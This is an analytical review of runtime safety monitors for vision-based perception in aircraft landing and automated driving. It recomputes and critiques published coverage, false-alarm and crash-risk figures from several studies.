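The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training or validation. Each image shows one runway, and the detector makes an error if it misses the runway or reports a box in the wrong place. Without a monitor, the detector erred on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last three were calculated from them for this report.

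| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Domain + statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
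| Domain + activations | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| Statistics + activations | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors leave errors in 10.5% of all images, about half the 20.2% without monitors. But they also reject 31.1% of all images even though the detector was right. The detector is still wrong in 17.7% of the images they accept, so a pilot or computer has little more reason to trust an accepted runway position than without the monitors.

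The three monitors reject 40.8% of the images and catch about 215 errors. Rejecting the same share at random would catch 40.8% of the errors, or about 182, and leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%. Most of the fall in residual hazard, from 20.2% to 10.5%, therefore comes from using the detector less often.

Only the activation monitor clearly beats chance. It caught 4.0 errors per 100 images, almost twice as many as rejecting the same number of images at random would have. The domain and image-statistics monitors have an advantage over random rejection that is small enough to be luck in a test of this size. Adding the image-statistics monitor to the other two removes a further 13% of the images without lowering the error rate among accepted images.

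Dario and colleagues note that the combined monitors' gains are close to the sum of the individual gains, and conclude that the monitors complement one another. The results also fit a weaker explanation, that the monitors raise their alarms independently of one another. In that case, the three together would catch 51% of the errors and reject 40% of the correct outputs, close to the measured 48% and 39%. Independent alarms overlap little, so their gains nearly add up even if the alarms are unrelated to the detector's errors.

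The availability cost somewhat overstates how much the domain monitor would reduce availability in normal operation. About a fifth of the test images lie outside the landing cone, where the system is not supposed to work, so rejecting them is correct whatever the detector reports. An aircraft on a normal approach would seldom leave the cone, so the monitor would seldom intervene. Inside the cone, the detector errs on 19.6% of the images, and the other two monitors catch about a third of these errors while rejecting 24% of the correct outputs. Outside the cone, the error rate is only slightly higher, at 22.4%, although the detector was not trained on such images. Guérin and colleagues describe this kind of generalisation.

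The image-statistics monitor rejected 19% of the test images. It cuts off 1% at each end of four statistics, so it could have rejected at most 8% if the test images had resembled the training images. The 79 test runways evidently look different from the 22 training runways in brightness, colour or detail, or else the fitted curves describe the training data poorly. More runways in the training data would probably reduce these false alarms.

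### Images in which the detector found nothing

The published figures also point to a gap in the activation monitor. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. With one runway per image, that amounts to about 1,730 correct boxes, 260 wrong boxes, and 480 images without a correct box. Even if every wrong box lay in a different one of those 480 images, the detector reported nothing at all in about 220, a tenth of the test set. (A detection rate of 78.1% also implies errors in at least 21.9% of the images, slightly more than the stated 20.2%. The paper does not explain the difference.)

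The activation monitor examines the activations belonging to reported boxes, so it cannot check an image without a reported box. It caught errors in only 4.0% of the images and must have let most of those without a box pass. SMIRK's monitor had the same limitation.

For a landing aircraft, a rule that treats every image without a box as an error would close the gap, because a runway must be in view inside the cone. On this test set, the rule would catch errors in roughly 10% of the images, as many as the three monitors catch together, without rejecting any correct output. A missing box is probably less dangerous than a misplaced one, since the navigation system can detect that it has received no position. A stop-sign detector has no equivalent rule, because most road images contain no stop sign.

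### Noise, blur and fog

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways, at three strengths each. The position data stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not help detect the damage. The table shows six of the 15 conditions, with percentages calculated from the published scores.

| Condition | Detector's error rate | Statistics monitor: errors caught | Statistics monitor: correct outputs rejected | Activation monitor: errors caught | Activation monitor: correct outputs rejected |
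|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under strong noise or strong defocus blur, the image-statistics monitor removes every error by rejecting every image. Under strong frosted blur, it rejects 72% of the images and misses 30% of the errors. The monitor can only recognise the condition and cannot separate correct from wrong outputs within it. In light fog, it even rejects correct outputs slightly more often than errors. Recognising the condition is very useful under strong noise, where four out of five outputs are wrong. In heavy fog, however, the detector is still right 71% of the time, and the monitor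 rejects almost all of its outputs.

Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such damage is rare. But if it is rare, false alarms in normal conditions matter more. Suppose 1 landing image in 100 has medium noise, at which the detector errs on 60% of images. For every 100 images, the monitor then prevents 0.6 errors caused by noise but rejects about 15 correct outputs in normal conditions. Wider limits on the four image properties might still catch strong noise, which changes an image drastically, and accept most ordinary images. The published results cover only one setting, so they do not show how far the limits could be widened.

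The activation monitor performs worst under the same conditions as the detector. Under strong noise it catches 6% of the errors and rejects 46% of the correct outputs, so the outputs it accepts are more likely to be wrong than the detector's outputs overall. Images in which the detector reports no box probably explain much of this. Dario and colleagues also point out that a monitor using the detector's internal values is affected by the same disturbances as the detector, and they recommend filtering out damaged images before they reach the activation monitor.

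### The overlap threshold and the synthetic images

The error rate of 20.2% depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the true one, so it does not mean that one landing in five would go wrong. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many applications accept an overlap of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues require 0.7.

A strict overlap threshold makes sense for landing, but overlap is a poor measure of danger. The next stage of the system crops the image to the predicted box and looks for the runway's corners there. A box that extends 10% beyond the runway on each side contains all four corners, but it counts as an error because its overlap is only 0.69. A box that cuts off the last quarter of the runway counts as correct, with an overlap of 0.75. The safety gain therefore includes some harmless errors, and the residual hazard omits some harmful ones.

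*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) reports that two larger YOLO detectors scored 97% and 98% on LARD images under a standard accuracy measure based on overlap. The scores fell to about 1% when a predicted box also had to contain the whole runway.

The choice of images also limits the results. LARD contains some real footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. The position data come from the program that rendered the scenes and are exact, whereas an aircraft's sensors have errors. Many test images show the same runway, so the 2,212 images provide less independent evidence than the same number of images of different runways would. At 130 knots, an aircraft flies the 3 nautical miles of the cone in about 80 seconds. Because the researchers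 scored each image separately, the experiment does not show whether errors and false alarms are scattered over that time or persist.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is too low for safety-critical systems. They aimed to compare types of monitor and deliberately chose a simple algorithm for the image statistics. More elaborate monitors have appeared since 2025.

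### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the true dimensions of the runway, which a general object detector lacks. A network marks the runway's four corners in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each. A program calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit these corners, then projects the real corners into the image from that position and attitude. If the marked and projected corners differ by more than the estimated uncertainties allow, the monitor rejects the result. Satellite-navigation receivers use a similar method to detect a faulty satellite signal.

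In the paper's example, the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No camera position could make the real runway look like that, so the differences are large. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation images, the monitor's score clearly separated the falsified cases from the normal ones. The paper does not report the monitor's coverage of the network's own errors.

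This check cannot detect some errors. The four corners supply eight coordinates, and determining the aircraft's position and attitude takes six, which leaves only two for the check. If all four corners shift together, a slightly different position fits them perfectly and the monitor accepts them. Valentin, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. A misaligned lens could shift the corners together, and so could a network that marks a parallel runway instead of the correct one. The domain monitor's position limits might catch the second case if the aircraft's other sensors are accurate enough to tell the runways apart.

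### Stronger monitors of activations and unknown objects

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for the internal representations of a network that marks runway corners. The network describes each small patch of the image by 384 numbers. An algorithm breaks these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges or threshold markings and others to the style of a particular image source. The researchers treat a pattern as relevant to the task if it appears about equally often in images from four sources. The monitor rejects an image if too few relevant patterns are active.

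The monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bad cases in this test were image crops that contained none of the four runway corners, so the result shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view. A harder and more useful test would measure whether it detects when the network marks a visible runway badly. The network's mean error is 4.4 pixels and its median error is 1.9, which suggests that it produces enough bad outputs to run that test.

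Research on general object detectors has advanced further in finding unknown objects. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) presents PLUM, a method that needs no additional training. PLUM takes the activations inside a reported box from a layer before the detector discards information its known classes don't require, and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the averages of those classes. It then compares this distance only with those of known objects whose boxes are similar in size and match in whether the edge of the image cuts them off.

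This grouping matters because activations change with box size, even among objects of the same kind. With a single threshold meant to reject 5% of known objects, the rejection rate in individual groups ranged from almost 0% to 20% on one dataset and to 37% on another. PLUM kept it between about 1% and 8%. The same grouping might help with runways, which appear tiny at 5 kilometres and fill much of the image shortly before touchdown.

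PLUM's AUROC lies between 0.91 and 0.98 on four standard tests. At a setting that rejects 5% of known objects, it catches between 56% and 86% of unknown ones. But the tests count every detection in an image of known objects as one the monitor should accept, even if the box is misplaced or the label is wrong. The figures therefore measure how well PLUM recognizes unfamiliar inputs, and they cannot be used as coverage in a failure budget. In one of the four tests, PLUM could also partly distinguish the two collections of images by background alone, which suggests that some of its success there did not depend on the objects.

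Changing the detector can prevent some errors that the monitor would otherwise have to catch and raise an alarm for. Wu, He and colleagues trained a YOLO detector further to stop it from reporting unfamiliar things as known objects. This reduced such false detections by 91% on a collection of road images.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantees

All these monitors need an alarm threshold, and conformal prediction is a method of choosing one with a guarantee. Suppose a monitor gives every output a suspicion score, and engineers have recorded the scores of 99 failures. They set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these scores. If the next failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold, so that the monitor misses it, is therefore at most 10 in 100. In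 general, with N recorded failures and the threshold at the k-th lowest score,

probability of missing the next failure ≤ k ÷ (N + 1)

The calculation is valid for any distribution of scores, provided that the new failure and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of camera, season or detector can violate this condition.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues used the method to tune one warning system for drivers and another for a robot's grip. They could guarantee a miss rate of ε with as few as 1 ÷ ε recorded cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that N failures can guarantee a miss rate no lower than 1 ÷ (N + 1), which is about 4% for the 25 failed quadcopter flights in that study.

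The rule of three requires about three times as many recorded failures as the conformal method because the two guarantees differ. The conformal guarantee limits the miss rate averaged over all the sets of failures that engineers might have recorded. With four failures and the threshold at the lowest score, this average is at most 20%, but the chance that the particular threshold misses more than 20% of future failures can be as high as 0.8⁴, or 41%. To be 95% confident that it misses less than 20%, the engineers need 14 failures, about as many as the rule of three requires. An average guarantee is too weak for the safety case of one aircraft type, which depends on the single threshold its developers chose.

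The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A monitor that produced random scores could have the same guarantee of 90% coverage, but it would also reject 90% of correct outputs. Engineers can instead calibrate the threshold on successes, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots and limits the share of successful runs that have any false alarms. For a landing, a limit per run is more useful than a limit per image. An 80-second approach at 10 images per second produces 800 images, and if each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost every approach would have at least one.

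Tests on road images show that guaranteeing a limit on missed objects can lead to many false detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, adjusted the confidence threshold of a YOLO detector to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept it within the limit, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. On night images from another collection, staying within the same limit led to between 43 and 117 false detections per image, far too many for a car to act on.

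The underlying method, from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), does not penalise false detections. In one of the paper's examples, the detector reports the moon as a kite, which does not affect the guarantee. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that engineers first state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If they would accept 9, the system keeps every detection that has at least a 1 in 10 probability of being real. Engineers then set the trade-off explicitly, whereas SMIRK's developers set it indirectly through the number of cylinders in their images. Taylor and colleagues have not yet added a guaranteed miss rate to this rule.

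Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the runway detector's boxes instead of to an alarm. They measured how far the boxes fell short of the true runway on each side, and enlarged all later boxes by a margin derived from these errors. They aimed for at least 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway, and 74% to 77% did. The enlarged boxes were 11% to 16% longer and wider on average. Making even a perfect box 16% longer and wider reduces its overlap with the runway to 0.74, close to the limit at which Dario and colleagues would count it as an error.

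Up to 30% of the boxes may still cut off part of the runway, and lowering that limit would require larger margins. The guarantee also applies only to runways that the detector has found, so the system would still need a rule for images with no box.

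## A monitor for hazardous detection errors in road traffic

Dario and colleagues counted every badly placed runway box as an error, even if it would not have endangered the landing. This simplification matters more in road traffic, because a street scene can contain dozens of objects and a detector often misses one that has no effect on the car's path. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that uses conditions such as weather and brightness to predict whether an object detector will miss something. They tested it once on all misses and once on hazardous ones only. The monitor's rules are human-readable, so engineers can also use them to specify where the detector may operate.

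### Rules with gradual boundaries

An ordinary rule might classify a detector as unreliable whenever image brightness is below 20. It would raise an alarm at 19.9 but not at 20.1, although the detector handles both images almost identically. A fuzzy rule avoids this jump because it can apply partially, to a degree between 0 and 1 called the membership.

Each rule in the monitor is built around a prototype, a typical combination of conditions. In words, one of the learned rules is:

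IF the conditions resemble clear weather, a city street, night, brightness 18.2, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12, THEN the detector is unreliable.

The membership of a new image depends on its distance d from the prototype:

membership = 1 ÷ (1 + d² ÷ σ²)

Here σ² is the average squared distance between the prototype and the images that formed the rule. Membership is 1 for an image that matches the prototype exactly, 0.5 at a distance of σ, and 0.1 at 3σ.

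Each rule also contains a linear formula that turns the conditions into a score, close to 1 if a miss is likely and close to 0 if not. Fuzzy systems of this type average the scores of their rules, weighted by membership. If an image has a membership of 0.8 in a rule with a score of 0.9, and 0.2 in a rule with a score of 0.1, the weighted average is 0.74. This is closer to 1 than to 0, so the monitor raises an alarm.

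The features in the distance formula must be rescaled to a common scale, because otherwise brightness would largely determine which rule applies. Brightness is 18 in one learned prototype and 111 in another, while clearness is 0.12 and 0.48 in the same two prototypes.

### How the monitor learns its rules

The training data come from BDD100K, a public collection of real driving images labeled by weather, type of road and time of day. Salvi and colleagues took its 10,000 evaluation images, removed those with undefined labels and split the rest into 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. A program added brightness, contrast, clearness and yes-or-no values for blur and low contrast, giving each image eight conditions. The researchers then ran YOLOv5x6, a large publicly available detector, on every image and recorded whether it missed an object.

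The monitor learns from one image at a time. It first predicts whether the detector missed something, and the result updates a running record of the monitor's accuracy. It then trains on the correct answer. If the conditions fit an existing group of images, the algorithm adjusts that group's prototype, width and formula. Otherwise it starts a new group. It also merges or deletes groups that contribute little. Engineers can supply their own prototypes at the start, and they can continue training the monitor after the detector is retrained.

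The algorithm formed ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One was the dark city streets in the rule above, and the other was city streets by day under an overcast sky. The algorithm rated snowy city streets by day as reliable. The rules record only associations. Detection may have been less reliable in overcast scenes simply because they contained more cars to miss.

Salvi and colleagues turned the ten prototypes into a written operational design domain in the ISO 34503 format. It permits clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather on city streets and highways, and excludes the two unreliable combinations. However, each exclusion lists only the prototype's values, such as a brightness of 18.167, and not how far the group extends around them, so read literally, the exclusions rule out almost nothing. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent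 its group poorly, and they rely on the monitor to catch what the written domain leaves out.

### Any missed object or a hazardous one

A detector that misses a car directly ahead can cause a collision, but missing a parked car on the far side of a junction usually has no consequences. Salvi and colleagues therefore call a miss hazardous if the object lies in a marked region in front of the detector's own vehicle. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses a similar filter in a monitor that compares several detectors and ignores their disagreements outside a calculated safety zone.

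The monitor needs less coverage if only hazardous misses count as errors. According to counts reconstructed from the published scores, 1,088 of about 2,291 test images (47%) contain a missed object, but only 13 (0.6%) contain a hazardous miss. If at most 1 image in 1,000 may contain an uncaught error, the monitor has to catch 99.8% of the images with a miss when every miss counts, but 82% of the images with a hazardous miss when only those count.

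It also changes what counts as a false alarm. A monitor that perfectly identified all misses would reject nearly half of the images, and 1,075 of its 1,088 alarms would be for harmless errors.

The filter is risky because a child on the pavement may be outside the region in one image and in front of the car a second later. Salvi and colleagues also consider only missed objects, so they don't count a false detection as hazardous, even if it makes the car brake unnecessarily.

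### Test results for both kinds of error

Salvi and colleagues compared the fuzzy monitor with four others that predict misses from the same conditions. One raises alarms at random, one uses Gaussian naive Bayes to combine separate probabilities for each condition, one is a decision tree that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and one is a neural network. The table gives rounded values of the published safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC).

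| Monitor | SG, any miss | RH, any miss | AC, any miss | SG, hazardous | RH, hazardous | AC, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

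The sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for every monitor, but for any miss it varies from 0.396 to 0.475, probably because the researchers divided by different totals. The scores convert almost exactly into whole numbers of images if the total is 2,626 (all validation images) for the random, decision-tree and fuzzy monitors, and about 2,291 for the other two. The smaller total matches the 87% of images that lie inside the written domain. If so, the test images for all four trained monitors included the same 1,088 with a miss, and the random monitor raised an alarm on half of the 2,291 images, as it should.

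| Monitor | Images with any miss caught | Images without a miss rejected | Hazardous misses caught | Images without a hazardous miss rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 49% | 4 of 10 | 50% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% | 5 of 13 | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 45% | 3 of 13 | 46% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% | 11 of 13 | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 3% | 0 of 13 | 4% |

None of the monitors is clearly better than chance. The neural network caught 11 of 13 hazardous misses because it rejected more than three quarters of all images. The fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms, 46 of them on images with a missed object. With 84 random alarms, about 40 would have been on such images. None of the fuzzy monitor's alarms caught a hazardous miss, but 84 random alarms would also have caught none about 60% of the time.

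Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor reduces residual hazards without compromising availability. Availability remained high only because the monitor rarely intervened. They attribute the low safety gain to the limited room for improvement in a domain where the detector already works reliably. That explanation doesn't fit the first test, in which the detector missed something in almost half of the images.

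A better defence of the rules is that the test left out the conditions in which they should help most. The researchers removed images outside the written domain before the comparison and assumed that a separate monitor would handle them. The rules may therefore have prevented misses that the table omits. Checking this would require counting the misses among the excluded 13% of images.

The rules caught none of the 13 hazardous misses, but with so few cases, their true coverage could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Salvi and colleagues also trained the rules to predict misses of any kind, not hazardous ones specifically. The eight conditions don't describe where the traffic is, so two images with the same weather and brightness receive the same prediction even if the detector misses a distant car in one and the car ahead in the other.

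### From missed frames to collisions

To connect the detector's errors with vehicle safety, Salvi and colleagues use a template for assurance cases from Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*. It begins with the driving situations in which a perception error could cause a crash, and identifies for each the sequence of errors that would do so. The probability of such a crash is then a product:

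crash probability = exposure × probability of the dangerous error sequence × probability that the sequence leads to a crash

Salay and colleagues analysed one situation, a stopped car ahead, for a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h with a lidar detector running at 10 frames per second. A tracking program keeps the stopped car in its record until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames. Using physical calculations and simulation, they found that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds at the worst moment, about 20 metres from the stopped car, causes a collision. This interruption takes 5 more missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. Scattered misses can also be dangerous, so the researchers assumed that any 14 misses among the 55 frames of the approach cause a crash.

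The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary test frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Salay and colleagues added a margin for sampling error and obtained upper limits of 6.7% and 11%. The margin was larger for crowded scenes because there were only 67 test frames, compared with 1,479 for ordinary scenes. Using these limits, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 14 misses as about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. Most of the risk from crowded scenes comes from the shortage of test images, so collecting more of them might lower the bound more than improving the detector would.

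The two kinds of scene together give an upper bound of 1 crash in 10,000 encounters. Assuming one stopped car every 500 metres, or one encounter in about 450 frames, the bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At a constant 40 km/h, a car would have 80 such encounters an hour and up to one crash every 125 hours. Salay and colleagues leave the acceptable rate to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

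The binomial formula, like Pai's calculation, assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If that happened with 1 stopped car in 1,000, these cars alone would cause ten times as many crashes as the calculated bound permits.

Salvi and colleagues fill in the same template for their camera detector and arrive at 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, about 2,300 times the earlier figure. Their calculation differs, as do their detector, sensor and images. They use an error rate for single frames, 0.23, and conservatively treat each hazardous miss as a crash, so the tracker's memory does not reduce the result. Taken literally, the bound permits a collision in almost one of four encounters with a stopped car. The example shows how to assemble the evidence, but it would not support a claim that the car is safe.

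If a safety expert rejects the bound, Salvi and colleagues propose training the monitor on more data to discover new groups of conditions. This could exclude further conditions from the domain, but it would not make the detector miss fewer cars in the remaining ones. The calculation does not include the monitor's coverage, though including it would not change the result here because the measured coverage of hazardous misses was zero.

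### A monitor trained on degraded speed signs

Real driving images contain few hazardous misses from which a monitor could learn. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* gets around this shortage by producing failures artificially. The 2024 experiment starts with 4,110 small images of German speed-limit signs, which an existing classifier reads with an accuracy of 98%. A program then adds haze and blur. For haze, it mixes every pixel with a fixed haze colour:

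new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the haze colour remains. For blur, the program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Five strengths of each effect give 25 combinations and 102,750 images. After looking at the results, the researchers reduced the maximum haze to 0.8 and the maximum blur to 0.6 to avoid unrealistic images.

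They measured the classifier's accuracy for each combination and used it to assign all images in that combination to one of three classes. Above 70%, the car may drive normally. Between 40% and 70%, it must limit its speed so that it has more time to read the sign, and below 40% it must stop or hand over control. The combinations fell into these classes in a ratio of 15 to 7 to 3. A second neural network learned to predict the class from the image alone and was right for 92% of the test images.

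Always answering "drive normally" would have been right 60% of the time, so the network did learn to recognise the degradation. But the test was easy, because the researchers split the images at random after degrading them. Most test images therefore had a close match in the training data, showing the same sign with slightly more or less haze. The test also contained only the 25 combinations used in training.

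The 92% figure also does not measure the monitor's coverage, because each label describes the classifier's average accuracy under a combination of haze and blur, not whether it read that particular sign correctly. Under a combination with 75% accuracy, the correct label is "drive normally" for every image, including the quarter that the classifier misreads. The fuzzy monitor's training labels are more specific because they record what the detector did on each image.

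The 70% and 40% thresholds are illustrative. The researchers note that different thresholds could produce more missed dangers or more false warnings, and that drivers or engineers may ignore or switch off a monitor that warns too often. They suggest requiring several high-risk images in a row before the monitor raises an alarm.

### Artificial fog and real fog

The haze formula covers the whole image evenly, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured how much such differences matter. For many networks that label every pixel of a street scene, they compared scores on artificially altered images with scores on real images of fog, rain, snow and night.

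Averaged over 15 artificial effects, the correlation with the real scores was 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted the scores in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

Later comparisons also give mixed results. In *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of cameras that track their own position, tests with artificial rain and fog correctly predicted which of two programs would do better in real rain and winter. Tests with artificial lighting changes predicted the wrong one for a real evening, and no artificial effect predicted the size of the real errors. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), one video model did better than another under all four artificial driving conditions but worse under every real one.

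These studies compare whole models, but a monitor trained only on artificial fog must also recognise real fog, and the classifier's accuracy must fall at about the same density in both. Even a correlation of 1 between model scores would not guarantee either. The speed-sign paper tests its monitor only on artificial degradation and leaves more realistic, uneven effects to future work.

### Shared blind spots

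A learned monitor can fail for the same reasons as the function it checks. If neither was trained on examples of cars lying on their sides, the detector may miss such a car and the monitor may not flag the error, even if the monitor's average coverage is high.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors designed to flag images in which a detector has missed a person. Three methods that relied on the detector's own internal features did little better than guessing on ordinary photographs, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54. The paper's own monitor also uses DINO, a general image network trained separately and without labels. This monitor learns to compare DINO's features with the detector's and raises an alarm when the two diverge. It reached an AUROC of 0.93.

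Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the photographs. Among the images that the new monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, so the share of people missed fell by 57%. In rain, snow and fog, unfamiliar conditions where a monitor is most needed, the share missed fell by only 16%. Part of the advantage on ordinary photographs comes from training with examples of the detector's failures, which the three simpler methods lacked. But a monitor that used such examples and DINO without the detector's features raised the share found only to 69.1%. An outside source of knowledge therefore helps most when combined with information about the detector.

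The monitor that Salvi and colleagues built does not use the detector's internal features. They can train it on different images than those used to train the detector, and people can inspect its rules for gaps. These are advantages, but they did not increase coverage in the tests. The monitor also requires labels for the weather and type of road. People supplied these labels in the experiment, but a moving car would need another source, preferably one that does not depend on the same camera. Salvi and colleagues recommend larger datasets and additional safeguards.

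The speed-sign monitor is also a neural network and receives the same image as the classifier. Its task is easier because it only has to recognise haze and blur, not read the sign. It can therefore correctly warn about an illegible sign. But a sticker that turns a 30 into an 80 leaves the image sharp, with no haze or blur for the monitor to detect. Which failures the monitor misses depends on which effects the engineers thought to include. The researchers suggest covering more effects but do not test the monitor on failures with other causes.

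In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) search for such gaps directly. Their monitor predicts collisions from the messages that a driving system's components exchange. A program looks for simulated scenes in which the monitor is wrong and adds them to the monitor's training data. On dangerous situations the monitor had previously missed, this method improved a combined score for coverage and justified alarms by up to 13.2 points more than other ways of choosing scenes. The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. The monitor also depends on the detector's list of objects, so a car that the detector never reports is also missing from the monitor's input.

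*TRIM* (2026) tracks a lidar detector's internal activations over several frames to find missed objects. It separates failures from successes better than an otherwise identical monitor that uses a single frame, but the paper presents it as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safeguard.

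## A simulated car whose monitor caught less after retraining

A monitor that has its own sensor and no learned parts can still lose coverage when engineers retrain the component it monitors. Terrosi and colleagues showed this in a simulated car. They trained the neural network that drove the car and left its monitor, an emergency brake, unchanged. Between two stages of training, the network became safer when driving without the brake, but the car with both crashed slightly more often.

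### Five stages of one driver

The driver is a single network that converts sensor data directly into driving commands. It produces no list of detected objects that a monitor could check, so the monitor can only react to what the car is about to do. The researchers trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, and saved a copy at five points during training.

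The monitor uses a lidar, a sensor the driver does not have. A conventional program groups the lidar's measurements into objects and compares two successive measurements to estimate how fast the car is approaching each object ahead. If the remaining distance is too short for the car to stop safely, the program applies the emergency brake.

The researchers ran the tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. They chose 150 starting points and gave each a random route through 15 other locations. They combined every route with four levels of traffic. The default level has 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map, and the other levels double the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The researchers made four random variations of each combination and tested every stage of the driver on the resulting 2,400 scenarios. A trip ended at the first crash or at the destination.

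### How replaying a crash measures coverage

Rerunning each trip with the brake switched on would not have measured coverage. A false alarm early in the trip could slow the car, so that it reached a crossing a few seconds later and never met the pedestrian it had hit before. This would count toward the monitor's coverage even though the car had avoided the crash by accident.

Terrosi and colleagues therefore recorded the starting conditions and every action of the driver, then replayed the trip exactly. The monitor ran during the replay but could not brake until 2 seconds before the recorded crash. From then on, an alarm stopped the car if there was enough room. Coverage is the share of recorded crashes avoided this way.

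Every alarm before the last 2 seconds counted as false. This rule is a little harsh, since an alarm 3 seconds before a crash may be a correct early warning.

### A safer driver in a less safe car

The table shows crashes per kilometre. The last two columns give averages of the published rates for the four traffic levels, with each level weighted equally.

| Training stage | Without monitor, default traffic | Coverage, default traffic | With monitor, default traffic | Without monitor, average | With monitor, average |
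|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.60 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.72 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.69 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.174 |

The monitor prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. But the driver did not improve steadily with training, and its best versions were from stages 2 and 5. Between those stages, the driver's own crash rate in default traffic fell by 42%, but the share of crashes the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%, so the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.120 to 0.125. With twice as many vehicles on the map, the driver alone crashed 26% less often at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the car with the monitor crashed 18% more often.

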